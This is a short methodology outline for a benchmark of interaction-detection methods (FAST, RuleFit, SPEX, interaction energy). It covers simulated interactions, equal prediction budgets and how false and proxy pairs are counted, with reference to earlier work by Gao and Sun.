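1. Simulate data from a function with several kinds of interaction: a pair with main effects, a pair without them, a finely patterned pair, a pair that matters for 1% of rows, a balanced product of three features, and an effect inside a diagonal region of a map. Add noisy copies of some of the features.
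2. Train one model on the data, and check by changing its inputs that it has learned each interaction. If it hasn't, no method that examines the model can find it.
3. Give every method the same rows and the same number of predictions from the model. FAST and RuleFit would treat the predictions as labels.
4. Rank RuleFit's interactions by the interaction energy of the fitted rules, with a corresponding score for triples, instead of by support.
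5. For each kind of interaction, record how often each method finds it, and count false pairs and proxy pairs separately.
6. Repeat everything with new data, and compare the methods two at a time.

Step 3 would change how some methods work. Suppose there are 50 features and the budget is nine million predictions. FAST and RuleFit need one prediction per row, so they could label every row available. SPEX could explain about 400 rows. Interaction energy could cover all 1,225 pairs, but only with a 6-by-6 grid and 200 background rows instead of the 12-by-12 grid and 3,000 rows that Gao and Sun use. The coarser grid might miss the finely patterned pair, and a test with unlimited queries would not reveal this problem.

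Step 5 needs a minimum size for an interaction. Trained models pick up slight interactions from noise, as Gao and Sun point out, so without a minimum almost no reported pair would count as false.

Gao and Sun came closest to this design when they compared interaction energy, TreeSHAP and H² on the same fitted models. They did not run FAST or RuleFit on those models' predictions, and they counted only pairwise interactions in their benchmark.
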